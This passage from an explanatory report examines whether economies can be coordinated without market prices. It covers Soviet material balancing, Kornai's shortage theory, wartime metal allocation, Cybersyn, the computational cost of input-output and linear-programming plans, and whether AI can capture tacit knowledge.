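No published estimate seems to divide the whole adjustment among forecasts, human decisions and price changes. The three are also hard to separate. When a supplier switches to fibreglass, a price prompts the switch, a person decides to make it, and software then has to forecast sales of the new product. The study of retail prices measures only the price changes that reached shoppers.

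### The disruptions of 2026

The war with Iran made oil, plastics, aluminium and freight less predictable. *The Iran war has companies stockpiling like the Pentagon* (Occhino, 2026) reports that the Swiss packaging company SIG let its inventory grow by about €80 million in the first half of 2026, partly as a deliberate reserve. SIG also added surcharges that covered its higher costs, and its profit margin rose. In an August survey of supply chain professionals, 81% said their companies were stockpiling or about to, and more than a third planned price increases within six months.

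Governments can also plan for shocks by holding reserves. China had built up record oil stocks before the war, and by June it had cut its imports from more than 11.5 million barrels a day to under 7 million. This eased the shortage for buyers worldwide and helped push the oil price below $70 a barrel in early July, though analysts warned that prices could return to nearly $90 once China resumed heavy buying. Oil traders also helped by tracking and rerouting tankers in real time, much as Walmart reroutes its trucks, but they were guided by market prices.

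When many companies build reserves at once, they can make a shortage worse. Suppose a factory uses 100 rolls of packaging a week and decides to increase its reserve by 200 rolls over ten weeks. Its orders rise to 120 a week, although it uses no more packaging. If it later runs the reserve down at the same rate, its orders fall to 80. A supplier that sees only the orders could mistake these changes for a boom and then a slump. SIG told analysts that it might reduce its extra stock by the end of the year or keep it, depending on how volatile markets remained.

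## What happened in economies planned without market prices?

The Soviet government planned its industry mainly in physical quantities for about sixty years. Factories still kept accounts in roubles, paid wages and bought from each other, but officials fixed the prices, and a factory generally needed an allocation in the plan before it could buy steel. For comparison, the United States allocated metals by quantity during the Second World War, and Chile tried to manage its state factories with a computer in the early 1970s.

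### Material balancing

Gosplan, the Soviet planning commission founded in 1921, relied mostly on material balances. Merchants and Mechanics' *An Economic History of Russia* (2017) describes a balance as a table of where the units of a good will come from and how the economy will use them. Production, imports and existing stocks go on one side, and all the users go on the other. Planners tried to make the two sides equal in roughly four steps:

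1. Political leaders chose their priorities, and Gosplan turned these into provisional output targets.
2. Ministries divided the targets among their factories, which replied with requests for steel, coal and other inputs.
3. Gosplan added up the requests for each good and compared the total with the expected supply.
4. If there was a shortfall, Gosplan raised the output target for that good, arranged imports or cut somebody's allocation.

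Suppose steel mills plan to make 100 tonnes, and the makers of rails, machines and kettles request 40, 50 and 20. The balance is 10 tonnes short. Gosplan could raise the mills' target to 110, but if each tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, the mines have to dig another 5 tonnes. If each tonne of coal uses up 0.1 tonnes of steel in mining equipment, the mines need another 0.5 tonnes of steel, which takes another 0.25 tonnes of coal, and so on. The steel target that covers all these needs is about 110.53 tonnes.

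A clerk could finish this calculation in a few minutes for two goods, but in a real economy each revision affects many other balances, which in turn affect more. It was easier to leave the steel target alone and give the kettle factory 10 tonnes instead of 20. Linz reports in *Material Balances* that Soviet planners did much the same, leaving the official price of a scarce good unchanged and limiting how much of it low-priority sectors received. These were mostly sectors making consumer goods.

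A computer can follow such a chain to the end, so better computing would fix this fault. It would also let planners work with a longer list of goods. Gosplan itself balanced only 1,943 items in 1973, according to P2P Foundation's *Material Balance Planning in the Central Planning System of the Soviet Union*, though these covered 70% of industrial production. Supply agencies and ministries handled others. Merchants and Mechanics puts the total at fewer than 30,000 balances for about 12 million different goods, counted down to types of ball bearing and sizes of brown shoe. Each balance therefore covered at least 400 goods on average.

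P2P Foundation's *Soviet Central Planning* explains that a plan could balance in total and still be inconsistent in detail, so planners had to amend it throughout the year. Suppose factories want 60 tonnes of thin sheet steel and 40 of thick, and the mills roll 30 of thin and 70 of thick. The balance for sheet steel shows 100 tonnes of both supply and demand, but the factories are 30 tonnes short of thin sheet. Separate balances for thin and thick sheet would solve the problem if the mills didn't know how much thin sheet their customers wanted. But if they knew, and rolled too much thick sheet because it was faster to roll and their target was in tonnes, somebody would also have to make them follow the more detailed plan.

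Much of the data was false as well. Linz reports that managers expected high targets, so they ordered more inputs than they needed and reported less capacity than they had. Planners could cut every request by a tenth, but then a manager who had asked for the right amount would go short and would probably ask for more the next year.

Factories could distort their results too. Fyodor Kushnirsky worked for almost 14 years at a Gosplan research institute in Ukraine before emigrating. In *Soviet Planning*, Kushnirsky (1982) explains that until 1965 a factory's main target was the gross value of its output, which included unfinished goods. Managers understated the volume of unfinished goods in the plan and overstated it afterwards. For example, a factory with a target of 100 might promise 95 in finished kettles and 5 in half-made ones. If it then finished only 80 and reported 20 in half-made ones,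 it would meet the target, but its customers would get 15 less than planned.

The government's 1965 reform judged factories by their sales instead. This gave them a reason to finish their kettles, but a customer who has waited months for a kettle may well accept a bad one. By 1981, Kushnirsky thought the reform had clearly failed to achieve its goals.

### What planners did with Kantorovich's methods

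Even a perfectly consistent set of balances wouldn't have shown planners whether a better plan existed. Some Soviet scientists therefore wanted to use mathematical optimisation, and Kantorovich's linear programming was the obvious tool. The Central Economic Mathematical Institute in Moscow worked out a system of "optimal planning" based on it, but the proposal remained controversial.

According to Kushnirsky, Gosplan's leaders never put modelling results directly into a plan, though they could take them into account when they set targets. Researchers could lose their jobs if Gosplan rejected their results, although in the cases Kushnirsky remembered, the research had been very poor. Kushnirsky's team built statistical models of national income, employment and investment, not linear programs, so this is only indirect evidence about Kantorovich's methods. Still, an optimal plan would have required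 far more change from Gosplan than a forecast of national income, which it could have used without changing how it allocated steel.

Official doctrine was another obstacle. Soviet Marxism treated labour as the only source of new value, while Kantorovich's valuations also give a value to a scarce machine or field. An optimiser would also have needed an agreed objective. The five-year plan for 1971–1975 called for consumer goods to grow faster than the means of production, which Kushnirsky describes as a reversal of the usual order. In practice, the means of production again grew faster. A program using the official priorities of 1971 would therefore have calculated the best plan for goals that the system didn't follow.

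Faster computers would have helped with the arithmetic, but the optimiser would still have used managers' inflated requests. Kushnirsky thought most Soviet planners were well qualified, and that if an economy's principles don't work, nobody should expect that "a sage will do much better than a fool". The computerisation programme of the time was meant to make planning more efficient by centralising more decisions, whereas the 1965 reform had been partly meant to give factories more choice.

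### Kornai's explanation of shortage

The Hungarian economist János Kornai argued that socialist economies would have had chronic shortages even with competent planners. He attributed this to what he called the soft budget constraint. When a state factory spent more than it earned, the government usually kept it open by covering the loss with a subsidy, a loan or a tax concession. The manager's bonus and career depended mostly on output, so he had a strong reason to avoid running short of steel and almost no reason to avoid holding too much.

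The newsvendor rule, which retailers use to balance the cost of a missed sale against the cost of unsold stock, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a factory's need for steel averages 100 tonnes with a standard deviation of 30. Each missing tonne costs it 4 in lost bonuses, and each surplus tonne costs it 2. Under the rule, it should order 113 tonnes. If the government covers nine-tenths of the cost of surplus steel, each surplus tonne costs the factory only 0.2, and it orders 150. If the government covers the whole cost, the factory has no reason to limit its order.

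Steel stockpiled at one factory is unavailable to others, so an economy can have large stocks and severe shortages at the same time. A manager who has had to stop production for lack of steel will try to keep more in future, which worsens the shortage. Shops that inflate their orders during a shortage behave similarly, but they usually have to pay for what arrives.

Higher prices don't solve the problem if buyers don't bear their own losses. If the cost of a surplus tonne doubles from 2 to 4, a factory that pays the cost itself cuts its order from 113 tonnes to 100, but one whose losses the government covers completely doesn't change its order. Kornai therefore rejected price increases as a remedy for socialist shortages, and also rejected market socialism (Ellman, *János Kornai*, 2021). The argument is a serious objection to Lange's scheme, which relies on managers ordering less steel when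 its price rises.

A simpler explanation, that officials set prices too low, fits households better than factories. A family has a limited income and nobody to cover its losses, so raising the price of meat shortens the queue, though poorer families then eat less of it.

Better data would have exposed some of the hoarding. With reliable warehouse records, Gosplan could have refused 150 tonnes of steel to a factory that already had 60 in the yard. Large retailers have such records for their own stock, and their ordering software has no bonus that depends on holding plenty of it. But a government that knows which factories waste steel may still keep funding them, because closing a factory leaves its workers without jobs and its customers without a supplier.

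### Steering an economy by stock levels

Kornai also helped show that producers can coordinate without prices or a central plan, at least in a simple model. In *Autonomous Control of the Economic System*, Kornai and Martos (1973) compare an economy to the human body, which controls breathing and digestion without conscious thought. They ask how much of an economy could run this way, with each firm watching its own stocks.

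Ligeti and Sivak, in *Control in Economy Based on Non-Price Information*, restate the model and its assumptions. Each industry makes one good from a fixed recipe, as in the input-output tables of the economist Wassily Leontief, and the economy as a whole produces more than it uses up in production. Households' consumption is given in advance. Firms can observe their stocks and sales exactly, nothing happens at random, and every stock is above zero at the start. There is no central office, and every firm follows the same rule:

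change in output = change in sales + *c*² × (normal stock − actual stock).

The constant *c* sets how strongly the firm responds. Buyers follow similar rules for the inputs they keep in store.

Suppose a factory normally holds 100 kettles but has only 80, and its output currently equals its sales, which stay constant. If *c* is 0.5 a week, *c*² × 20 is 5, so the factory starts raising its weekly output by 5 a week. After about three weeks it has 100 kettles again, but it is now making 10 more a week than it sells, so the stock keeps rising until it reaches 120. The factory cuts output while the stock is above 100, and the stock falls back to 80 about 12.6 weeks after the start. The cycle then repeats forever, like a weight bouncing on a spring without friction.

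The stock never settles, but the economy can keep working as long as no stock runs out. For this, the normal stock has to be larger than the swing around it, which is

√(*g*² + (*d*/*c*)²),

where *g* is the gap between actual and normal stock at the start and *d* is the initial difference between output and sales. In the kettle example, the swing is 20. If the factory instead started with its normal 100 kettles but with output 60 a week below sales, the swing would be 60/0.5, or 120, and the kettles would run out. With *c* at 0.7, the swing would be only 86. Ligeti and Sivak prove that if every stock starts at its normal level, a strong enough response keeps the whole economy working.

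Firms can also stop the cycle by responding to how fast their stock is changing, which works like friction on the spring. Suppose the factory in the original example also lowers its weekly output at a rate equal to the current difference between output and sales. The stock then climbs to 96 in six weeks and approaches 100 without going past it.

Ligeti and Sivak also consider changes in how much people want to hold. A household with a week's food in store may feel that five days' worth is enough, while one with an empty cupboard may want eight or ten. If these changes come in cycles of about the same length as the cycle in stocks, the swings keep growing, an effect engineers call resonance. Panic buying and the hoarding that Kornai described could both change desired stocks, so the assumption of a fixed normal level is probably the weakest part of the original model.

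A shop with a base-stock policy uses similar information but also counts goods already on the way, which prevents much of the overshooting. Neither the shop nor the factory in the model needs a price to tell that stock is low.

The shop usually needs prices to choose its target stock, whereas the model takes the normal stock as given. Firms in the model have fixed recipes, so they can't replace aluminium with fibreglass, and nobody has to compare the cost of two methods. The model also sets no ceiling on output. If a tin mine failed and no other mine could produce more, stocks would fall to zero, the rule would still require tin that nobody could supply, and users would have no guidance about who should give it up.

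Kornai and Martos's model is good evidence that stock counts can keep goods flowing in an economy where people have already decided what to make and how. They didn't offer it as a complete system. They divided an economy's control mechanisms into low and high degree, and classed stock signals as low-degree.

### The Controlled Materials Plan

The United States allocated metals by quantity in the Second World War because factories had orders for more ships, tanks and aircraft than the metal supply allowed. At first, under the Production Requirements Plan, each manufacturer applied for its own materials. Time magazine reported in 1942 that red tape had crippled the plan. Ferdinand Eberstadt, a planner at the War Production Board, designed the replacement in six weeks.

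His Controlled Materials Plan covered steel, copper and aluminium. Every quarter, the Board divided them among fourteen "claimant agencies", including the Army, the Navy, the Maritime Commission and the Office of Civilian Supply (U.S. Naval Institute, 1943). The agencies passed their shares on to the manufacturers working for them, which passed some on to their own suppliers. The plan took partial effect in April 1943 and full effect in July.

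Allocating metal to whole programmes helped to prevent mismatched parts. Suppose that 100 aircraft each need 4 tonnes of aluminium for the body and 1 tonne for the engines, but only 400 tonnes are available. If manufacturers apply separately, the engine makers might receive the full 100 tonnes they need and the body makers only 300. They could then make engines for 100 aircraft but bodies for only 75. If one agency receives all 400 tonnes, it can order matching parts for 80 aircraft.

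To work out such figures, the Board needed bills of materials, which list how much metal goes into each product. The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) contains instructions for these lists. They also made some false requests easier to detect. If a lorry takes 2 tonnes of steel, a request for 2,600 tonnes to build 1,000 lorries is too high. But an agency could still ask for more lorries than it needed, and bills of materials could not be used to decide whether steel should go into lorries or merchant ships. That decision depended on military strategy and each agency's influence.

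Modern computers would have made the paperwork much faster and might have rescued the earlier plan. But the later plan had advantages that a peacetime planner would lack. It controlled only a few metals, and winning the war took priority over most other goals. Manufacturers also still paid for their metal, hired workers for wages and earned profits on government contracts, so the plan replaced prices mainly in deciding who got the metal. American munitions output continued to rise in 1943, but new factories were opening at the same time, so the plan's own contribution is hard to measure.

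### Cybersyn

Chile's socialist government under Salvador Allende wanted current data on the industries it was taking over. Fernando Flores, a Chilean official, invited the British management consultant Stafford Beer to help, which led to Project Cybersyn. Cabinet (2012) describes a plan to manage the national economy in close to real time with a single mainframe computer, specially written software and a network of telex machines, which sent typed messages between offices. The project also included an economic simulator and an operations room.

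In October 1972, 40,000 truck drivers went on strike against the government. The New Statesman presents the strike as the moment when Cybersyn proved its worth, but Shalizi's *Project Cybersyn*, which draws on research by the historian Eden Medina, gives a much more modest account. Officials used the telex network to direct the trucks they still controlled and keep some goods moving, but they don't seem to have used the forecasting software or the operations room at all. Telex's main advantage over the telephone was that it left a written record, and Shalizi thinks telegrams would have worked just as well.

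The strike is therefore evidence that fast communication helps in an emergency. An official who learns that one town has flour and another has an empty truck can send the truck to collect the flour, without a forecast or a price. The strike provides little evidence about planning by computer. Better software might have found more efficient routes for the trucks that were running, but most of the missing capacity belonged to owners who opposed the government. Higher freight rates might have persuaded some of them to return, though a political strike is not mainly about rates.

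The strike ended in November, after Allende brought military officers into the cabinet. Cybersyn was still incomplete when the armed forces overthrew the government on 11 September 1973, and the coup ended the project, as Medina recounts in *Project Cybersyn*.

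## Could the calculation be done for a whole economy?

Soviet planners at Gosplan rarely had time to work out how a change in steel output would affect the need for coal, and how that would in turn affect the need for steel. A computer can do this for millions of goods, but the result is only the set of outputs that would meet a given list of demands. Choosing the best of all possible plans is a much harder calculation. People who disagree about whether computers could plan an economy are often thinking of different calculations.

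### Meeting a given list of demands

Suppose that final users want 100 tonnes of steel and 50 of coal. As in the Gosplan example, a tonne of steel takes 0.5 tonnes of coal and a tonne of coal takes 0.1 tonnes of steel. Leontief's input-output method finds the total outputs by solving

*x* = *Ax* + *d*.

Here *d* is the list of final demands and *x* is the list of total outputs. *A* is a table showing how much of each good goes into one unit of every other. *Ax* is what producers use up in making *x*.

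A computer can start by setting outputs equal to final demands. It works out the inputs those outputs need, adds them to the final demands to get new outputs, and repeats.

| Round | Steel | Coal |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 50 |
| 1 | 105 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 102.5 |
| 3 | 110.25 | 105 |
| 4 | 110.5 | 105.13 |
| Final answer | 110.53 | 105.26 |

The outputs settle as long as the economy can produce more than it uses up in production, but they do so more slowly if industries use a lot of each other's output. In most of the artificial economies that Fernández Salguero generated, each round eventually leaves about 55% of the previous error, so 24 rounds reduce it to roughly a millionth. In the most tightly linked ones, each round leaves 82%, and the same precision takes about 70 rounds.

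An economy with ten million products, each with a hundred direct inputs, has a billion recipe entries. Each round therefore takes about a billion multiplications, and a computer that does a billion a second would finish 24 rounds in 24 seconds. The full table would have 100 trillion entries, but the program can skip nearly all of them because they are zero. A kettle factory, for example, uses no fertiliser.

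Simulations with invented data support this estimate. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (Samothrakis, 2020) solved the equation for up to 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods, each with up to 2,000 inputs. This took less than 20 seconds on a desktop computer, though the table had about a ninth as many entries as the one above.

### Cockshott and Cottrell

Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell argued in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993) that modern computers could support detailed planning in physical units. Fernández Salguero describes their proposal as combining input-output calculation, repeated balancing and labour accounting.

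Labour accounting would give planners the common unit that Mises thought in-kind planning lacked. Suppose a tonne of steel takes 2 hours of work at the mill and a tonne of coal takes 3 at the mine. If the planner also counts the work that went into the coal used to make the steel, the steel used to mine that coal, and so on, the totals rise to about 3.68 hours for a tonne of steel and 3.37 for a tonne of coal. A planner could then compare a steel kettle with an aluminium one by the total hours of work in each.

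However, two recipes that take the same number of hours would look equally good even if one used much more of a scarce metal. An hour of a surgeon's work also isn't interchangeable with an hour of a porter's. Samothrakis, who favours planning, accepts that some of the Austrian economists' criticisms of how Marx treated skilled labour still sound valid.

Cockshott and Cottrell seem to have won the argument about computing speed, at least for this first calculation. Samothrakis cites a 2004 *Quarterly Journal of Austrian Economics* review of their book to show that even opponents of planning no longer see computation as the obstacle.

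But the basic equation treats all production as happening in the same period. Like Kornai and Martos's model, it also gives each good a single recipe and sets no limit on capacity. If the mines in the example can dig only 90 tonnes of coal, the calculated output is still 105.

Samothrakis's own system addresses some of these gaps. Planners would recalculate the plan every night. Factories would report how their needs change with output, such as how much milk they need for one, two or three pounds of cheese. Planners would assign citizens to a limited number of consumption profiles and judge the plan by its worst result. If people with one profile got all their rice but only 60% of their medicine, the plan would score 0.6 at most.

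Samothrakis tried the idea on an imaginary village of 1,300 people that makes two consumer goods and one tool. When the village invested part of its output, deliveries grew exponentially. In runs where some stock was sometimes lost at random, villages that invested too little collapsed and never recovered, a danger that would not have appeared without the random losses.

Samothrakis assumes that everyone cooperates with the plan. The system is meant to supply basic necessities and leave scarce goods to the market, so it avoids most of the conflicts over who should get what.

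### Choosing the best plan

If factories can use several recipes and capacity is limited, the planner has to choose which to use. The planner can do this with linear programming, as in the warehouse example with kettles and toasters. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, asked how long this calculation would take for a whole economy.

A good commercial program could at that time solve problems with 12 or 13 million variables in a few minutes. That was enough for one variable for each of the Soviet Union's 12 million or so products. But the plan needs a separate variable for each product in each place, because a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow. A thousand places, which Shalizi considered a very low figure, would make 12 billion variables.

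The best guarantee then known for such problems was that the number of steps grows in proportion to

(*m* + *n*)^1.5 × *n*² × log(1/*ε*),

where *n* is the number of variables, *m* the number of constraints and *ε* the error that the planner will accept. If *m* grows along with *n*, the work grows as *n*^3.5, so a thousand times as many variables take about 30 billion times as long. Even if the smaller problem took only one second, the larger one would take about a thousand years.

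Shalizi also considered several ways to reduce the computation. Accepting a rougher plan saves little, because finding an answer within 1% of the best still takes about half as many steps as finding one within 0.01%. Calculating only the prices, and letting factories respond to them, takes as much work as calculating the plan itself.

Splitting the problem would save far more time. A thousand separate problems of 12 million variables each would take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. But all industries draw on the same supply of labour, so the separate plans would conflict. Shalizi compares each part to a firm, and the conflicts to the disorder of a market. Prices for the shared resources can reduce these conflicts, much as Amazon uses capacity prices to fit separately calculated orders into one warehouse network. Amazon's experiment had only one shared limit, on storage, while an economy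 has many.

The thousand-year forecast is weak, however, because the formula gives only an upper limit for the hardest possible problem. Without its constant factors, that limit is about 6 × 10²⁴ steps for 12 million variables. A computer doing 100 billion steps a second would need nearly two million years, yet by Shalizi's account real programs needed minutes. They must have taken far fewer steps than the limit, so the number of steps might also grow more slowly with problem size than the formula implies.

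| If the work grows as | Time for 12 billion variables, if 12 million take one second |
|---|---|
| *n* | 17 minutes |
| *n*^1.5 | 9 hours |
| *n*² | 12 days |
| *n*³ | 32 years |
| *n*^3.5 | 1,000 years |

A planner would need to know which row of the table applies to real economic data, and can't work that out from worst-case theory. If the smaller problem took five minutes instead of a second, every running time in the table would be 300 times as long.

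### The proofs of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released AI-generated solutions to two famous problems about linear programming. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) describes both.

One is a new strongly polynomial algorithm. The number of steps a polynomial algorithm needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In the new algorithm, the limit on arithmetic steps depends only on the numbers of variables and constraints. With the older ellipsoid method, the number of steps can also grow with the number of digits in the data, so a labour limit of 150.0371 could take longer to handle than one of 150.

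This settles an important theoretical question, but a planner can't infer much about running time just from knowing that the limit is polynomial. A limit that grew as *n*^10 would also be polynomial, and it would rise by a factor of 10³⁰ if the problem became a thousand times larger.

The other result concerns the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs. In the warehouse example, the plans that stay within both limits form a four-sided shape. Its corners are an empty warehouse, 75 kettles, 100 toasters, and 50 of each. The simplex method moves along the edges from corner to corner, for example from the empty warehouse to 75 kettles and then to the best plan, 50 of each.

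Larger problems have far more corners. Under the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a reasonably short path along the edges always joins any two corners. OpenAI proved the conjecture false, so a simplex method that visits only exact corners must sometimes take more steps than any polynomial limit allows.

Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, explains why this hardly matters in practice. The smallest counterexample that the proof constructs has so many dimensions that the number is a 1 followed by about 10¹⁹ zeros, while Shalizi's economy has only 12 billion variables. Working programs also use tricks such as shifting the limits slightly, so they don't stick to exact corners. Huiberts and co-authors had already proved that a simplex method with such shifts runs in polynomial time.

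On the same day, OpenAI also proved a limit on how fast anyone can multiply two large tables of numbers, an operation used in many other calculations. For tables with *n* rows and columns, the ordinary method takes about *n*³ multiplications. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, recounts how Volker Strassen reduced the power to 2.81 in 1969 and others reduced it to about 2.371 by 2024. OpenAI reached 2.25 in October 2026, and its November paper proves that no method can have a lower power. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) points out that this limit applies to methods built from arithmetic operations, and that nobody has proved one for circuits that work on individual bits.

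Maier expects no change in practical computing, because the power describes only how the number of steps grows for very large tables. For example, a method that took a million times *n*^2.25 steps would be faster than the ordinary method only for tables with more than 100 million rows, and storing one such table would take about 80 million gigabytes.

The result matters even less for the first calculation in this section, because each round multiplies a table by a single list of outputs rather than by another table, and skips the zeros. With ten million products, this takes a billion multiplications, while *n*^2.25 would be more than five million billion.

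### Whole factories and uncertain years

Linear programming treats factories as divisible, so its solution can include two-thirds of one. If a planner has 100 tonnes of steel for new plants, a kettle plant might take 60 tonnes and add 66 to the total being maximised, while a toaster plant takes 50 and adds 50. Kettle plants add more per tonne, so a linear program would build one and two-thirds of them, for a total of 110. Rounding down leaves one kettle plant and a total of 66. The best plan using whole plants is to build two toaster plants, which give 100, but the linear program's solution included none.

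With 50 possible plants to build or leave out, there are more than a million billion combinations. Good programs rule out most of them without checking each one, but it is hard to predict how well this will work. ojAlgo's *MIP Benchmark* (2026) reports that a tiny problem with whole-number decisions can be harder than a very large one. It began with 148 test problems that had at most 1,000 variables and 1,000 constraints. None of the programs solved them all, and each solved some that others could not. The wider collection includes problems that no program has solved.

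Many computer scientists used to believe the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that the work needed to solve the worst problems of this kind grows exponentially with the number of decisions. *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models proved the hypothesis false in October 2026, so it can no longer be used to argue that whole-number planning is hopeless. But even if the work grows more slowly than exponentially, it can still become impractical. If the number of steps grew as 2^√*n*, a problem with 10,000 yes-or-no decisions would take 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰.

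Indivisible plants cause trouble for markets as well. Shalizi notes that fixed costs, such as the cost of running a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk however few passengers it carries, undermine the theorems about efficient markets and tend to produce monopolies. To compete with a market, a planning office would therefore need only a set of factories at least as good as the one investors would have built, and a program that stops before finding the best set may still find one that good.

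Time and uncertainty make the problem much larger. Ten million products in 1,000 places over 52 weeks give 520 billion quantities to plan. If ten important things, such as the cocoa harvest, can each turn out well or badly every quarter, there are 1,024 possible outcomes in a quarter and about a trillion sequences in a year, too many for any planner to prepare separate instructions for each.

Planners can instead make one plan from the current forecast and revise it as events unfold, as Samothrakis proposes doing every night. This keeps the calculation manageable, but a plan optimised for a single forecast won't include reserves for events outside it. Planners have to add those by a separate rule, as retailers do with safety stock.

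The planner also needs an objective that covers all these goods. Kantorovich sometimes avoided setting a weight for each good by fixing the proportions in advance, such as three nappies for every towel, and making as many sets as possible. Shalizi objects that someone still has to choose the proportions. Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, but officials would have to fill in billions of details, many of which favour some people over others. A firm avoids most of this difficulty because it can compare options by profit.

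### A simulated contest between a planner and two markets

Fernández Salguero tested a planner against two simulated markets in the same artificial economies, each with 150 sectors. The planner receives demand data with an error of about 3%, solves the input-output equation and gives priority to essential goods. The first market is an ordinary one, in which 140 firms adjust their output over ten rounds while prices rise for scarce goods and fall for plentiful ones. The second has smoother prices and extra supply from hedging.

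A separate part of the program scores the results on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality, poor quality, corruption and pollution, so lower scores are better. It uses 25 random sets of weights to avoid choosing a single set.

| Average loss | Planner | Second market | Ordinary market |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ten economies | 0.102 | 0.268 | 0.307 |
| Five further economies | 0.110 | 0.270 | 0.313 |

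The planner did better than both markets in all fifteen economies. In a simulated fuel crisis, it left 8% of the demand for essential goods unmet, against 67% in the second market and 78% in the ordinary one. A program that searched for conditions in which the planner would do worse found none, though it tried only 18 steps for each type of economy. In the closest case, a supply crunch, the planner's loss was 4% lower than the second market's under the least favourable weights.

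Fernández Salguero then shows why this doesn't establish that planning is better. The planner uses the table of recipes to decide how much steel and coal the economy needs, but the firms don't use it or buy inputs from each other, so a coal shortage can't raise the price of steel by making it costlier to produce. The simulation therefore leaves out the way Hayek expected news of a tin shortage to spread.

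In a representative economy, 61 of the 150 sectors (40.7%) had no firm at all. The program assigns each firm to a sector at random, which leaves about 59 sectors empty on average. No firm can enter an empty sector, however high the price there rises. It gets only some informal supply and a fixed allowance from hedging of 10% of demand in the ordinary market and 22% in the second. Empty sectors probably don't explain the whole gap, since the ordinary market left 78% of essential demand unmet in the fuel crisis. The existing firms must have produced too little as well.

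The scoring also favours the planner. It sets the planner's violations of people's rights at zero in advance, so no test could reveal any. It also compares the planner's total output with final demand, although industry uses part of that output. If the mills in the earlier example could make only 100 tonnes of steel, the mines would need about 10 of them and final users would get 90, but the program would still record no shortage.

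Fernández Salguero simulated another hundred economies, and the planner won every time. But the same program generated them all, so they shared the same faults. The simulations are better evidence about speed, since ninety rounds of the input-output calculation for 2,600 sectors took less than a hundredth of a second.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would give the planner and the firms the same mines, factories, stocks and recipes, and score each side on what reaches final users. Firms would have to obtain their inputs, and could enter a sector if they paid to build a plant there. The planner would also have to use steel, labour and time to build new plants. Each participant would see only what someone in that position could know, and would have to pay for further information.

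The test should also separate the effects of planning from those of other policies. In the fuel crisis, the planner had a rule that raised supplies of essential goods towards 94% of demand wherever capacity allowed, while the markets had no emergency policy. Fernández Salguero recommends building such policies as separate parts that researchers can combine. Researchers could then run the planner with and without its priority rule, and the market with and without public reserves of fuel. If both did well with an emergency policy and badly without one, the policy would matter more than the choice between planning and markets.

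Researchers would have to fit the model to a real country's data, then let an independent team design new test cases after both sides' programs were final. They could also run the model on the data available just before a real fuel crisis and check whether it predicts the shortages, queues and prices that followed.

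## Can AI gather the knowledge that prices carry?

Even a fast planning program needs figures for what people want, what each factory can make and what else its inputs could produce. In August 2026 Martin Sandbu, the European economics commentator of the Financial Times, argued that AI could supply these figures. He wrote that a planned economy "was never remotely realistic — until now". INDEP, a network that supports democratic economic planning, reproduces this passage in *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026). Sandbu expects AI to go beyond prices by predicting "who wants, needs or can produce what at what cost".

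The economist Craig Pirrong quotes that line in Streetwise Professor's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem* and calls Sandbu's conclusions "utterly risible". He and other critics answer that people can't put some of this knowledge into words and have reasons to falsify some of it, and that some doesn't exist until somebody tries a new product or method.

### Knowledge held by the person on the spot

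Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but cannot easily put into words or data. A baker may feel that dough needs more water but be unable to explain how they can tell. In July 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines said that planning fails because productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting" and belongs to the people who acquired it at work, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted on the blog Cafe Hayek (DBx, 2026).

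Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI is making such knowledge easier to transfer, and they model the consequences. Suppose a company has a headquarters and two cafés, each with a manager. A manager can put effort into things that no contract can specify in advance, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Headquarters owns both cafés under central control, while each manager owns one under local control.

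Two numbers decide which works better:

- The coordination multiplier, *λ*, is how many times more a manager's extra effort produces when headquarters directs both cafés together than when it works with that manager's café alone.
- Local autonomy, *α*, is the share of the return on that effort that the manager could achieve without headquarters. It runs from 0 to 1.

Central ownership creates more value whenever

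*λ* > 1 + 3*α*.

The 3 comes from how the model divides the earnings. Each party gets the average of what it adds on joining the business, taken over all six orders in which the three parties could join. In two of these orders, the manager joins last, and the return on extra effort is the same whoever owns the cafés. In one, the manager joins when only headquarters is there. In the other three, headquarters hasn't joined yet, so the manager has to work alone.

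Suppose that an extra hour of effort adds 12 to earnings when the manager works with headquarters and one café. Leaving out the two orders that are the same either way, the manager's reward for that hour is

local ownership: 12/6 + 3 × 12*α*/6 = 2 + 6*α*

central ownership: 12*λ*/6 = 2*λ*.

A manager who doesn't own a café earns nothing alone, so the second line has no *α* in it. If *α* is 0.5, the reward under local ownership is 5. Under central ownership, it is 4 if *λ* is 2, and 6 if *λ* is 3. People at headquarters always have more reason to work hard when headquarters owns both cafés, so central ownership can also be better when *λ* is somewhat below the threshold of 2.5.

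Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's point about local knowledge by assuming that a café is useless without knowledge of local tastes, which only its manager can hold. When headquarters works with the first manager, it then gains nothing from having the second café, because nobody present knows how to run that café. The multiplier drops out, the reward under central ownership falls to 2, and local ownership is always better. If AI turns the managers' knowledge into data that headquarters can copy, the multiplier returns and the original condition applies again.

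Headquarters also has to be able to use the data. If it has *N* cafés but can keep track of only *K* of them, the condition for similar cafés becomes

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α* × (*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With 100 cafés and *α* at 0.5, the multiplier has to exceed about 3 if headquarters can follow 50 of them, but only about 1.5 if it can follow all 100. Faster AI therefore favours central control even if it uncovers no new knowledge. But AI can also give café managers the forecasts and supplier data that only headquarters used to have, which may make independent cafés practical where they weren't before.

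The model is about who should own the cafés. Under either arrangement, the cafés buy flour and sell cakes for money, and the model assumes that everyone can add up the output as a single quantity. Mises objected that planners couldn't do this for producer goods. A very large coordination multiplier would be a reason for one company to own every café in the country, but it wouldn't show how that company could choose between two ovens if ovens had no price.

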